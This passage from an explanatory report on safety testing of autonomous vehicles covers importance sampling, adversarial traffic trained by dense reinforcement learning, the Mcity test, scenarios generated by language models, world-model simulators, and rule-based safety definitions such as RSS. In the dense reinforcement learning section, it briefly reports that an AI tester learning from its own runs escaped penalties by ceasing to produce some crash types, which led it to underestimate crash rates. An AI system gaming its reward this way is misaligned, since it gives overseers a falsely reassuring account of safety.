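The weights are only as accurate as P. If dangerous cut-ins happen three times as often as the tester assumes, the true rate is three crashes per million km, but the tester will still report one. The reported standard error will still be 10%, because it measures only random sampling variation within the simulation, and more runs would shrink it without correcting the estimate.

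The estimated accident rate leaves out crashes in any situation the tester never generates. Suppose the car also hits people pushing bicycles, once every two million km. Its true rate is now 1.5 crashes per million km, but if nobody in the simulation ever pushes a bicycle, the estimate will still be 1.0.

Meeting the condition for unbiasedness is not much protection either. Suppose people pushing bicycles do appear, at their natural frequency, in the 10,000 runs without a cut-in. The chance of seeing even one crash involving them is then 1 in 200. In 199 tests out of 200, the tester will report about one crash per million km. In the other, a single crash with a weight of about 2 will raise the estimate to about 101. The average of all 200 results equals the true rate, but almost every regulator who ran the test once would get an answer that was a third too low, with no sign that anything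 was missing.

A small experiment with a language model shows the same weakness. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, to produce one chosen piece of text more often, then used its weighted output to estimate the probabilities of five events. The error was lowest for the exact event they had trained for. It grew when they widened the event to include other text or narrowed it by requiring additional text. The researchers call these results preliminary.

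A tester can save computing by letting a quick approximate model decide which runs count as failures, but this adds another error. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (2026) proves a bound in which this error depends on how well the approximate model performs near the boundary between failure and success. The bound has a separate term for how well the test covers the failures.

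### Training traffic to attack at the right moment

The weight for one cut-in is easy to calculate. On a longer drive, the tester chooses manoeuvres for many vehicles several times a second, and the weight of the run is the product of one ratio per choice. If the tester altered all those choices, the products would vary so much that a few runs would dominate the estimate.

Feng, Sun and colleagues avoid this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) by leaving nearly all the traffic unchanged. Their background vehicles, the simulated cars around the system under test, normally follow a model built from recordings of human driving. When they do, the ratio is exactly 1 and does not affect the weight. Only one vehicle at a time departs from natural behaviour, and only at selected moments.

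A formula called the criticality measure selects the vehicle and the manoeuvre. It multiplies each possible manoeuvre's natural probability by the estimated chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash within about a second. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the attacker. A neural network then sets the probability that the attack goes ahead. If a driver would naturally cut in at that moment with a probability of 0.0001 and the network sets the probability at 0.2, a cut-in multiplies the run's weight by 0.0005. If the driver does not cut in, the weight rises by about 25%.

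The network learns when to attack by reinforcement learning. A run without a crash earns nothing, and a run with a crash earns a penalty:

reward = −w(x) × w_b(x)

Here w(x) is the weight of the run under the network's current choices, and w_b(x) is its weight under the procedure that generated the training run. The average penalty equals the part of the estimate's variance that the network can change, so reducing the penalty makes the estimate more precise. The penalty is largest for crashes that are fairly likely in real traffic but the network would rarely produce.

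Ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because crashes are rare. Nearly all the training data come from moments when nothing the background vehicles did could have affected the outcome, and random variation in those data obscures the few informative moments. Feng and colleagues developed dense reinforcement learning, which deletes the uninformative moments and joins the rest, so that the reward at the end of a run passes directly back to the moments that affected it. If a vehicle forces the car to brake and another cuts in 2.8 seconds later, the network learns from those two moments without the 28 time steps between them. Feng and colleagues prove that the deletions leave the average learning signal unchanged and do not increase its variance.

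The researchers compared dense and ordinary learning on a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the test car on a three-lane highway and was rewarded for every crash. With dense learning, which discarded 99.3% of the time steps, the network learned to cause crashes, in one case by surrounding the car with three vehicles. It made no progress with ordinary learning, which used the same algorithm and all the data.

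A network that learned only from its own runs could avoid the penalty for some kind of crash by no longer producing it, which would leave that kind out of the estimate. Feng and colleagues tried this version, and it underestimated the crash rate. They therefore generated the training runs with a fixed procedure that attacks with a probability of 1% and otherwise follows natural behaviour. So an AI tester can learn to miss some kinds of failure, even when its designers have derived the reward directly from the quantity they want to improve.

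### How much faster is it?

Feng and colleagues tested a simulated car on 400-metre stretches of a two-lane highway. Measuring the crash rate to within about 30% would have taken 190 million runs in natural traffic. With the trained traffic, it took an average of 91,000, which was about 2,100 times faster. The speed-up ranged from about 940 to 2,300 times for other highways and for trips of up to 25 km, and was about 2,400 times for a model of a busy German roundabout. The trained traffic also gave an accurate estimate for another driving model that the network had not trained against, and did so about 1,000 times faster than natural traffic.

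To check for bias, they also ran about 234 million simulations in natural traffic. The trained traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often, but after weighting, the two crash rates agreed, as did the mix of crash types. This is good evidence that the weighting works. But judging by the published rate, the natural simulations contained only about 37 crashes, so the benchmark had a standard error of about 16% and a modest bias could have gone unnoticed. Both methods also used the same model of natural traffic, so their agreement is not evidence that the model resembles real roads.

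For the physical tests, the researchers used a Lincoln sedan running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car drove on two otherwise empty test tracks in Michigan, a 4 km highway loop and the urban streets of Mcity, a test facility at the University of Michigan. A simulator tracked the car's position, moved virtual traffic around it, and sent the positions of the virtual vehicles to the car by radio, so that it braked and steered in response to them. The crash estimate reached the required precision after 156 tests on the highway loop and 117 at Mcity, whereas tests with natural traffic would have had to number more than 20 million on either track. The paper bases its claim that the method can be up to 100,000 times faster on this comparison.

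That figure deserves less weight than the simulation results. With the full traffic model, the physical tests would still have taken around 10,000 loops, too many for an academic group, so Feng and colleagues used a simplified model. The larger speed-up therefore applies to less realistic traffic. The car also received the other vehicles' positions directly instead of detecting them with its own sensors, so the tests covered its decisions and control but not its perception.

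### A driving test at Mcity

The Michigan researchers have since built the method into a driving test for automated vehicles. The idea goes back to Mcity (2019), which asked, in response to the Tempe crash and a fatal Tesla crash, whether such vehicles should have to meet minimum standards before using public roads. By November 2023 Mcity had a two-part test and was trying it on a May Mobility shuttle due to carry older and disabled people in Detroit, according to the University of Michigan's *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (2023). The US Department of Transportation helped fund the research, as *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) acknowledges.

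*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version. Its Behavioral Competency Test resembles a human driving test and gives a pass or fail for each skill, such as turning left across traffic. A car fails a skill if it crashes even once. To set the difficulty of a cut-in, the researchers calculate how hard the car must brake to avoid a crash and compare that with how hard human drivers braked in recorded cut-ins. They leave out cases that need almost no response. They also leave out cases that need harder braking than any recorded driver managed, which removes most of the unavoidable crashes that other searches include.

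The test cannot cover every version of a skill. Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and they space easier cases further apart. Li and colleagues found that autopilots can pass a hard test but fail an easier version of it, which counts against this assumption.

The other part, the Driving Intelligence Test, sends the car on whole laps through simulated traffic and uses importance sampling to estimate its crash rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu et al., 2026) reports the results of both parts. A newer version of Autoware passed six of 14 skills. It stopped correctly at traffic lights and for pedestrians at crosswalks, but it hit pedestrians crossing elsewhere in 79% of runs and oncoming vehicles that strayed into its lane in 71%.

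In about 3,500 simulated laps, Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles. Human drivers in Michigan have 3.00 per million miles, a rate about 1,000 times lower. The researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of everything around it, so the estimate leaves out any crashes that faulty perception would have caused. But it includes contacts at under 5 mph, many of which would never enter human crash records. Neither point comes close to explaining a 1,000-fold gap. However, Autoware is a research platform, so its crash rate is weak evidence about commercial robotaxis.

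The laps also exposed faults in Autoware. At a small roundabout, it sometimes froze when an entering vehicle strayed slightly into its path. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions relative to each other, so a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed it. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of an intersection because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through.

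A Tesla using its Full Self-Driving software passed all ten of Liu and colleagues' track tests, five with a dummy vehicle turning left and five with a dummy child crossing the road. The car had to rely on its own sensors, so these tests did include perception. But if we treat the ten as random draws, a car that failed a quarter of such tests would still pass all ten about 6% of the time. Liu and colleagues present the trial only as a demonstration that their method works with a commercial car. Several of them also helped develop dense reinforcement learning, so the 2026 study is an extension of that work, not an independent replication.

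### Where do the natural frequencies come from?

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs, but somebody still has to measure how often dangerous situations occur. In the cut-in example, estimating the frequency of cut-ins to within 10% takes about 100 recorded cut-ins, or a million km of ordinary driving. Observing 100 crashes would take 100 times that distance, so the method gains its advantage by counting cut-ins instead of crashes. That advantage shrinks as the situation becomes rarer. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the chance of a crash at any given moment between one in a million and one in a billion, and shows that even enormous datasets give noisy estimates at such low probabilities.

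The Mcity researchers faced this problem because models trained on ordinary driving do not reliably crash as often as people do. They addressed it by simulating human error. At each time step, every simulated driver has some chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which leads to bad merges, red-light violations and other dangerous situations. The researchers repeatedly adjust the chances of different errors until the simulated crashes match real crash statistics.

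The resulting traffic has 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Liu and colleagues say this confirms that the simulation is realistic, but a close match would be expected because the model had been adjusted to fit crash statistics. A stronger check would be to predict crashes in a city whose records weren't used to adjust it. They also had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

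Human crash records also contain only situations that people handle badly. The vehicle that made Autoware freeze had strayed slightly into its path, which human drivers deal with all the time without crashing, so crash records don't show how often it happens. A model could therefore reproduce every kind of human crash at the right rate and still mispredict how often an automated car would get into trouble.

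How much an error in the model's frequencies matters depends on the decision. If they were wrong by a factor of three, Autoware would still be hundreds of times worse than a human driver. But if a system's estimated crash rate were half the human rate, the same error could mean it was actually more dangerous than a human driver. Such errors matter less when comparing two versions of the same software. In the cut-in example, a mistake about the frequency of cut-ins changes both versions' estimated crash rates by the same factor, so the ratio between them is still right. With many kinds of situation, the errors cancel only in part. An update may improve the car's response to cut-ins and worsen its response to pedestrians, and which version appears safer then depends on which situation is more common in the model.

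## What do language models and learned simulators add to scenario generation?

A parameter search starts from a scenario that somebody has already written. In the crossing example, the program could vary when the pedestrian set off and how fast they walked, but it could not replace the pedestrian with a fallen tree. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) calls such a fixed description a template and gives the example of a standard test in which the car ahead brakes. Testers vary the speeds of the two cars, but the template has no setting for a work zone, even though a work zone makes a crash much more likely.

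Experts write most templates by hand, and two kinds of AI could take over some of that work. A large language model can turn a written description into a scenario program, which a conventional simulator runs. A learned world model replaces the simulator and generates what the car's cameras and lidar would detect as the car moves.

### From a crash report to a test

*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) illustrates its method with a crash from a US federal database. The driver of a Chevrolet reportedly fell asleep on a two-lane road on a cloudy day, drifted across the centre line and hit an oncoming Volkswagen.

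A language model, GPT-4o mini, receives the written summary of the crash, a sketch of the scene and the relevant traffic laws. It first fills in a form covering the weather and time of day, the road, the vehicles, and the traffic rules at issue. It chooses most entries from lists, which leaves less room to invent details. The model then receives a second prompt to compare the form with the summary and sketch and correct any mismatches.

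A program with no AI converts the form into Scenic, a programming language for describing driving scenes. It picks a suitable stretch of road from the simulator's maps and replaces single values with ranges, so a speed of 10 metres per second becomes a range of 8 to 12. Safa and colleagues generated 2,000 random variations of each scenario this way. They ran the scenarios in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with Autoware driving one of the cars.

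A reconstruction can still differ a lot from the crash. The summary of this crash gives no speeds, so the program defaults to 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and the variations would take place at 29 to 43 km/h. The real speeds may well have been higher, since the Volkswagen's driver went to hospital by helicopter. If a report doesn't make clear which way the other vehicle was heading, the program treats it as oncoming, because that is the most dangerous arrangement. This is a reasonable choice for finding failures, but it makes the scenarios less representative of real crashes.

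### Programs that run but do not match

Language models often fail when they have to write a whole scenario program at once. *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collected 123 scenario descriptions from American crash data, United Nations vehicle regulations and a public driving benchmark. In one of them, the car ahead suddenly swerves to avoid a motorcycle standing in the lane. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash received these descriptions without examples or special guidance, none of the programs it wrote ran.

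Their own method has the model write the program in pieces, starting with the road layout, then adding the car under test, the other road users one at a time, and finally the conditions for starting and ending the scenario. The prompt at each step includes the code so far and a few examples of similar code. This method produced 94 working programs out of 123, compared with 37 and 20 for two earlier methods using the same model.

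A working program can still describe the wrong situation. Gao and colleagues had a person compare each working program with its description, and the average match was 76%. The match for moving objects was only 58%, a serious weakness because a test usually depends on how other road users move.

The choice of model also made a large difference. Five smaller open models produced at most two working programs each, and Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Flash. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* that small changes in a prompt's wording can produce substantially different scenarios. A regulator that changed its model or prompts would therefore have to check the output again.

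Models do better when they only have to extract facts. Safa and colleagues compared 50 forms completed by a model with forms written by people. The model got every entry about the weather and the road right, along with 98% of those about traffic rules and 97% of those about vehicles. In *Txt2Sce*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025) used a DeepSeek model to read Californian reports of accidents involving autonomous vehicles. It identified the number and type of other road users correctly about 97% of the time, but their positions only 88% of the time and their actions 90%. Both studies, like Gao and colleagues' study, suggest that language models handle scenery better than movement.

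Ji and colleagues corrected the model's mistakes by hand before generating scenarios in OpenSCENARIO, an industry-standard file format. All 33 scenarios ran, and 31 matched the original reports. Because of the manual corrections, these figures don't show how reliable the model would be by itself.

### Do the tests find failures?

Ji and colleagues tested Autoware using mutation rules that changed the weather, the vehicles and their movements, which turned the 33 scenarios into 4,373. They removed many of the near-duplicates and ran 1,832. Autoware showed 1,788 unexpected behaviours, including 179 collisions, though nearly two-thirds were abrupt turns or jerky acceleration and braking. The researchers traced some of these behaviours to specific defects by comparing scenarios that differed in one element and then reading Autoware's source code.

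This is good evidence that the tests are useful, but not that the language model made them useful. Ji and colleagues did not compare their method with another because, they said, no other tool turned written reports into the same file format. Making the same changes to 33 hand-written scenarios might have revealed just as many defects.

Safa and colleagues report that their scenarios consistently reproduced the traffic violations in the original crashes, but at least some of those violations were scripted. In one scenario, a brake failure forces a vehicle into an intersection, so its failure to stop doesn't measure how well Autoware makes decisions.

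In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison. They took 30 Autoware failures that a conventional search program had found and asked six language models for new versions of each. Engineers could use such versions to check whether a repair had worked. In the main condition, the models received an explanation of how the failure happened. In the control condition, they received only a summary of the scenario and a label such as "collision". The same program converted both sets, and every resulting file was valid.

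Only 65 of the 180 scenarios in the main condition clearly reproduced the original cause of failure, compared with 53 of 180 in the control condition. Chance could plausibly explain that difference (p = 0.10). When Cao and colleagues also counted partial matches, the totals were 99 and 80, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). But their test treats the 180 pairs as independent although they came from only 30 failures, so that p-value probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

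In one case, Autoware originally collided with a vehicle in its path, but the control scenario made it run a red light instead. A tester that counted every failure as a success would have missed the difference. Other scenarios could not be used as tests because the simulator froze or could not place a vehicle where the file specified.

For the nine failures that no model had clearly reproduced, Cao and colleagues gave one model the results of the earlier attempts and asked it to try again. It reproduced two in the next round and one in the round after that. It then wrote another 72 scenarios over two rounds without reproducing any of the remaining six.

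None of these experiments shows that language models find more distinct faults than a good parameter search with the same amount of computing. The field also lacks an agreed way to measure this. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 31 studies and identified the lack of standard metrics as a persistent gap. They propose measuring a method's academic influence, the availability of its code and data, and the range of driving conditions it covers, but acknowledge that none of these measures has been shown to predict how safely a driving system will behave.

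For now, language models are better used to supply the scenario template, with a search program choosing the numbers, as Parashar and Fan propose. This would also let officials describe a test in ordinary words, provided that somebody checked the resulting program.

### Simulated workers in a warehouse

The same approach can generate human behaviour for tests of mobile robots. *Vision Language Model-Based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1, a language model that also accepts images, to test a wheeled robot in simulation. The robot is made by PAL Robotics, a Spanish manufacturer, and works alongside people in warehouses.

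The model receives a labelled overhead picture of the warehouse, a grid of points where people can walk, the robot's route, and a requirement such as keeping a safe distance from others. It describes a plausible situation, assigns tasks to two simulated workers, and chooses the points they will walk through. It then checks its plan for mistakes. A separate program moves the workers and makes them react to the robot. After each run, the model receives everyone's positions and a score for how badly the robot broke the requirement, and it revises the workers' paths up to four times. It also uses a record of earlier scenarios to help it propose different ones.

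Wu and colleagues compared their full method with the same model working without the test results or the record of earlier scenarios. On all five routes, the full method led to more collisions in which the robot hit a person. The average rose from 0.7 to 8.0 on a route that passed close to boxes, but only from 1.2 to 1.3 on another. In a pilot study, the full method also beat random search.

The full method produced more varied descriptions and tasks, but in the collision tests the robot and the workers moved in less varied ways on every route. The model's different stories led to much the same encounter. Variety in generated tests should therefore be measured from what happens in the simulator.

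Wu and colleagues say that their method makes the workers' behaviour more realistic, but they did not compare that behaviour with recordings of real warehouse staff. All the tests took place in one simulated warehouse, so the collision counts don't show how often a physical robot would hit someone. PAL Robotics plans to use the tool, but its engineers recommend that an expert check the scenarios for invented or impossible details.

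### Simulators that generate the sensor data

A language model can describe scenarios that a conventional simulator cannot run, because the simulator supports only what its designers have built into it. Parashar and Fan started with 2,295 American crash records and removed those with redacted descriptions, which left 1,911. They then kept only the 235 crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because their simulator could not easily reproduce other movements, such as reversing. Their language model also changed some of the accounts, so the resulting scenarios might be plausible but were no longer recorded crashes. Where another driver had run into the back of the autonomous car, the model could substitute a situation that would better test the car's own driving.

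A learned world model avoids some of these limits. It is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what comes next, whereas a conventional simulator stores the position and shape of every object, moves the objects by programmed rules, and calculates what the sensors would detect. The world model generates a moment of sensor data, the driving system responds by steering or braking, and the model generates the next moment to fit that response. Because the driving system works from sensor data, the test covers its perception as well as its decisions.

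In February 2026, Waymo announced such a simulator, the Waymo World Model. It is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos to generate realistic, interactive 3D environments. Ordinary video contains no lidar data, so Waymo trained the model further to accompany its camera images with lidar output that matches Waymo's sensors.

Engineers can control the simulation in three ways:

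- **Driving actions.** They can replay a recorded drive with a different decision, for example to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. Simulators that only rebuild a scene from recorded footage break down when the car strays too far from its original route, because the cameras never filmed the new view. The world model fills in what is missing.
- **Scene layout.** They can rearrange the road, change the traffic lights, and place other road users or alter their behaviour.
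- **Language.** They can ask for a different time of day or different weather, or describe an entirely new scene.

The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's cameras and lidar would have detected. Long scenes are harder to simulate because they need more computing and their quality tends to deteriorate. Waymo says a more efficient version of the model can run them at scale.

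As evidence, Waymo published video clips and interactive lidar scenes, including a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The clips show that the model can produce convincing pictures, but a safety test needs evidence that the driving software responds to a generated scene as it would to the real one. Waymo gave no figures on that and did not describe any fault the simulator had helped to find.

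Outsiders have had similar trouble judging GAIA-1, an earlier world model from the driving company Wayve. Zhou and colleagues say its private training data and undisclosed design make its results hard to reproduce.

### Situations that nobody recorded

Waymo says that it can explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet", which is a narrower claim than exploring situations that nobody has ever recorded. Genie 3 can depict elephants, tornadoes and floods, presumably because there are plenty of videos of them. The combinations are new, such as an elephant as Waymo's lidar would detect it, or a street of palm trees covered in snow.

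New combinations are still valuable. An engineer may now be able to add a horse-drawn carriage to a simulation by typing a sentence, which weakens the objection that a simulator can't produce one unless somebody has put it in its library. But the engineer still has to think of the carriage. A language model could suggest it, as GPT-4.1 suggested tasks for the warehouse workers, although its suggestions also draw on what people have already described.

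Some failures occur in ordinary scenes and would be hard to find by generating strange ones. Tesla's software mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, for example, and a tester who asked for rare events would probably not have asked for a clear night with an ordinary moon. A world model might expose that kind of mistake, but only if it simulated many ordinary nights and reproduced the moon as the car's camera would record it.

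Accuracy is also hardest to check where a world model is most useful. Waymo can compare generated rain with the rain its cars have driven through, but if its cars have never encountered an elephant, it has no lidar recording of one from the road to compare with the generated version.

### Impossible physics and unknown frequencies

Diffusion models generate images or movements by gradually removing noise from random data. Zhou and colleagues warn that the results can look realistic even when vehicles move in ways that real ones could not.

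Suppose a world model shows a car braking from 50 km/h on a wet road. If the real car can slow by only 4 metres per second every second, it needs about 24 metres to stop once the brakes are on. If the model uses 7 instead, as on a dry road, the simulated car stops in about 14 metres. A pedestrian 20 metres ahead would be safe in the simulation but not on the road. If the model underestimated the braking instead, engineers would look for a fault that the car doesn't have.

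Scoring can be harder too. A conventional simulator tracks every object's position. If a world model produces only images and lidar points, another program has to work out from them whether the car touched anything, and it may be wrong. Waymo does not explain in its announcement how it scores these runs.

Importance sampling requires knowing how often a scene occurs in the real world. A scene generated from a request for an elephant or from a crash report doesn't come with that frequency, even if it is perfectly realistic.

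A crash in a generated scene can point engineers to a possible fault, but it can't support an accident rate until someone has measured how often such scenes occur on real roads and in what conditions. Suppose a car crashes in 5% of generated scenes in which a truck blocks the road facing the wrong way. Engineers could estimate from fleet recordings or police records how often cars meet such a truck, but they would also need to know the conditions, because the 5% depends on which trucks the model generates. If it mostly generates trucks that the car can see from far away in daylight, while real ones tend to appear round bends at night, the car will crash in more than 5% of real encounters.

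## How can "safe" be defined so that a machine can check it?

A computer can check a car's safety in two ways, and the same car can pass one check and fail the other. The computer can apply a rule to each situation to decide whether the car's response was acceptable, or it can compare the crash rate over all driving with a limit.

Suppose human drivers on some road network crash once per million km, and the regulator uses that rate as its limit. One driving system crashes only once per five million km, but always because it runs a red light when the sun is low behind the signal. It meets the limit but breaks a basic traffic rule. Another system obeys every rule but brakes so sharply for plastic bags that human drivers hit it from behind twice per million km. If the rules make the following driver responsible for keeping a safe distance, the system is not at fault in any of these crashes,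 but its crash rate is still twice the limit.

Official definitions of safety can leave open how to measure it. UN and European rules require an automated driving system to be free of unreasonable risk, judged against a competent human driver. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) points out that a regulator could measure this by accident statistics, rule violations or even changes in traffic flow.

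*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driving-technology company Mobileye, argues for defining safety by rules. It puts the chance of a death in an hour of human driving at one in a million and assumes that the public will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this on the road would take about 30 billion miles. That estimate is low, since the formula behind RAND's figures gives 90 billion for 95% confidence. With a rule, a single breach is enough to fail a car, and the record of the breach shows what went wrong. But rules cover only what their writers thought of, so they can miss kinds of crashes that a crash count would include.

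### Requirements that produce a score

A computer needs an unambiguous rule to check. *ScenicRules* (2026) uses signal temporal logic in its benchmark tests for driving systems. Requirements in this logic are built from measured quantities that must not fall below zero. Its timing operators are "always", "eventually" and "until", and each can have a time limit. For example, a rule using "until" could require that "the car stays still until the pedestrian has left the lane".

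A program can score how well a simulated run meets a requirement such as "always stay more than 2 m from the pedestrian". If the simulator records distances of 9, 4, 1.4 and 3 m as the car goes past, subtracting 2 from each gives 7, 2, −0.6 and 1. "Always" takes the lowest value, so the run scores −0.6. Engineers call this score the robustness of the run. A positive score means that the car met the requirement with that much to spare, and a negative one that it fell short by that much. "Eventually" takes the highest value instead. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. A program can therefore score a requirement of any length by scoring its simplest parts from the measurements and then combining those scores.

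A falsification program can use robustness as the score that guides its search, and any run that scores below zero is a failure. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes that calculating the score from highest and lowest values makes it change abruptly and gives it many low points that are not the lowest. Search programs therefore mostly use trial-and-error methods that do not need to calculate a slope.

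The score can also mislead a search. Suppose a car must stay more than 2 m from the pedestrian and below 50 km/h, but it comes 0.6 m too close while driving at 53 km/h. "And" takes the lower of −0.6 and −3, so the speeding guides the search and the near miss has no effect, unless an engineer has first put metres and km/h on a common scale. If a car must brake within half a second, the basic score can also be the same whether it brakes a tenth of a second late or never. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) adds averaged versions of the operators so that engineers can express such differences.

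Some conditions, such as "the other car is cutting in", have no obvious unit. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) scores them by predicting how the scene could develop, and trains a statistical model on those predictions to estimate the score quickly. A path-planning program that used these scores kept to traffic rules by a wider margin than the human drivers in the researchers' recordings. However, the scores depend on the quality of the predictions.

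### A formula for a safe gap

Temporal logic states a requirement exactly, but someone still has to supply the content, such as the 2 m in the example. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Corso and colleagues used to separate the car's faults from the pedestrian's, derives such distances from physics. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues intended it as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. It rests on five common-sense rules: drivers should not hit the car in front, should not cut in recklessly, should not insist on right of way, should take care where visibility is poor, and should avoid any crash they can avoid without causing another.

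The first of these becomes a minimum gap. In the worst reasonable case, the front car brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car is accelerating when this happens, takes a moment to respond and then brakes only moderately. To avoid a collision, the rear car needs a gap of at least

d = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f))

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
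- ρ is the rear car's response time;
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- b_r is the least the rear car will brake afterwards;
- b_f is the most the front car might brake.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

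Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. The minimum safe gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m. If the rear car's minimum braking (b_r) is 6 m/s² instead of 4, the third term falls to 36.75 and the gap to 22 m.

The car and the road may be the same in both cases. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, treats b_r as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, so the higher figure means accepting rougher stops. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, treat it as the least the brakes can deliver, so the higher figure assumes good tyres and a dry road. A lane of five-metre cars that keep exactly the minimum gap carries about 1,600 cars an hour if the gap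 is 40 m and 2,700 if it is 22 m. Whoever sets the parameters therefore sets the standard, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this should be the regulator. They also warn against extreme caution. If b_f has no upper limit, the last term disappears, the gap grows to 65 m, and the car has to treat every moving vehicle ahead as if it were standing still.

When the gap becomes too small, RSS classes the situation as dangerous and prescribes a "proper response". The rear car may take up to the response time to react, and must then brake at b_r or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that starts at a safe distance and always responds properly will never hit the car in front, provided that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_f. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks a proof of this with theorem-proving software,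 which makes an error in the reasoning much less likely.

Hasuo describes two uses for the result. The margin by which a car keeps the required gap can serve as a score, like robustness. A car that is 30 m behind another when it needs to be 40 m behind scores −10, so a search can find bad driving even when there is no crash. The rules can also run inside the car as a simple supervisor, which takes over from the main driving software when the gap is about to become unsafe. The proof then has to cover only the supervisor, which has the same role as the Etzionis' circuit breaker.

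### Agreeing on what to assume

RSS needs a figure for how hard the car in front might brake, and other safety models need similar assumptions. IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE (2022), defines the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model must take into account in a set of scenarios.

The standard specifies what developers must make assumptions about but lets them choose the values. A companion guide, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to find and justify suitable values. Two companies could both follow the standard even if one assumed that front cars brake at up to 8 m/s² and the other assumed up to 6 m/s². In the example above, the first company's cars would keep a gap of 40 m and the second's would keep 32 m. IEEE's working group also excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard's scope, and says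 that following the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

### Crashes that a competent driver would have avoided

A regulator can compare the car with a simulated human driver instead of calculating safe distances. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) does this for systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, originally at up to 60 km/h and now at up to 130 km/h. These systems must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

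Testers decide which collisions are preventable by running the same situation with a reference driver model. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the ADS must avoid it too. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a publication of the European Commission's research centre, the regulation offers two such models and applies them to three types of motorway event, including another car cutting in.

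One of the two, the fuzzy safety model, represents a defensive driver who brakes gently when a situation starts to look risky and harder as it becomes critical. "Fuzzy" means that the model grades risk on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of classing a situation as safe or unsafe. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the driver's settings as a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of up to 4 m/s², emergency braking of up to 6 m/s², and about half a second to build up to full braking.

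Suppose a car doing 80 km/h cuts in ahead of one doing 100 km/h. With these settings, the gap shrinks by roughly 4.2 m before the simulated driver reacts, and by another 3.8 m before the speeds match. Ignoring any gentle braking beforehand, a collision is therefore preventable if the other car cuts in more than 8 m ahead. A reaction time of 1.25 seconds would raise that threshold to almost 11 m, so an ADS that hit a car cutting in 9 m ahead would pass instead of failing.

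*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) shows that the choice of numbers used to describe a scenario can also change the result, by an amount that depends on the type of scenario, the driver model and the pass criteria. The fuzzy model ignores a neighbouring car until it is moving sideways towards the lane, whereas a good human driver might have reacted to its indicator before then.

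"Foreseeable" also needs a numerical definition. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) calls a situation foreseeable if the chance of meeting it on real roads is above a set threshold. It offers two ways to measure preventability. A tester can sample many cut-ins at their real frequencies and calculate the share in which a skilled driver would avoid a crash, or map the speeds and gaps at which such a driver would probably avoid one. The first method gives a rate and the second gives a rule for each situation, so the same legal phrase can support both kinds of check.

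A comparison with a human driver that starts when the other car cuts in takes the automated car's speed and position as given. A system that drives recklessly could therefore get into situations where no human could avoid a crash, and every resulting crash would count as unpreventable. The regulation partly addresses this by also requiring the system to anticipate risks and reduce them before a situation becomes critical. The system must also avoid any collision that it safely can without causing another, even if a human driver would have reacted too slowly to avoid it. This requirement is almost identical to the fifth RSS rule.

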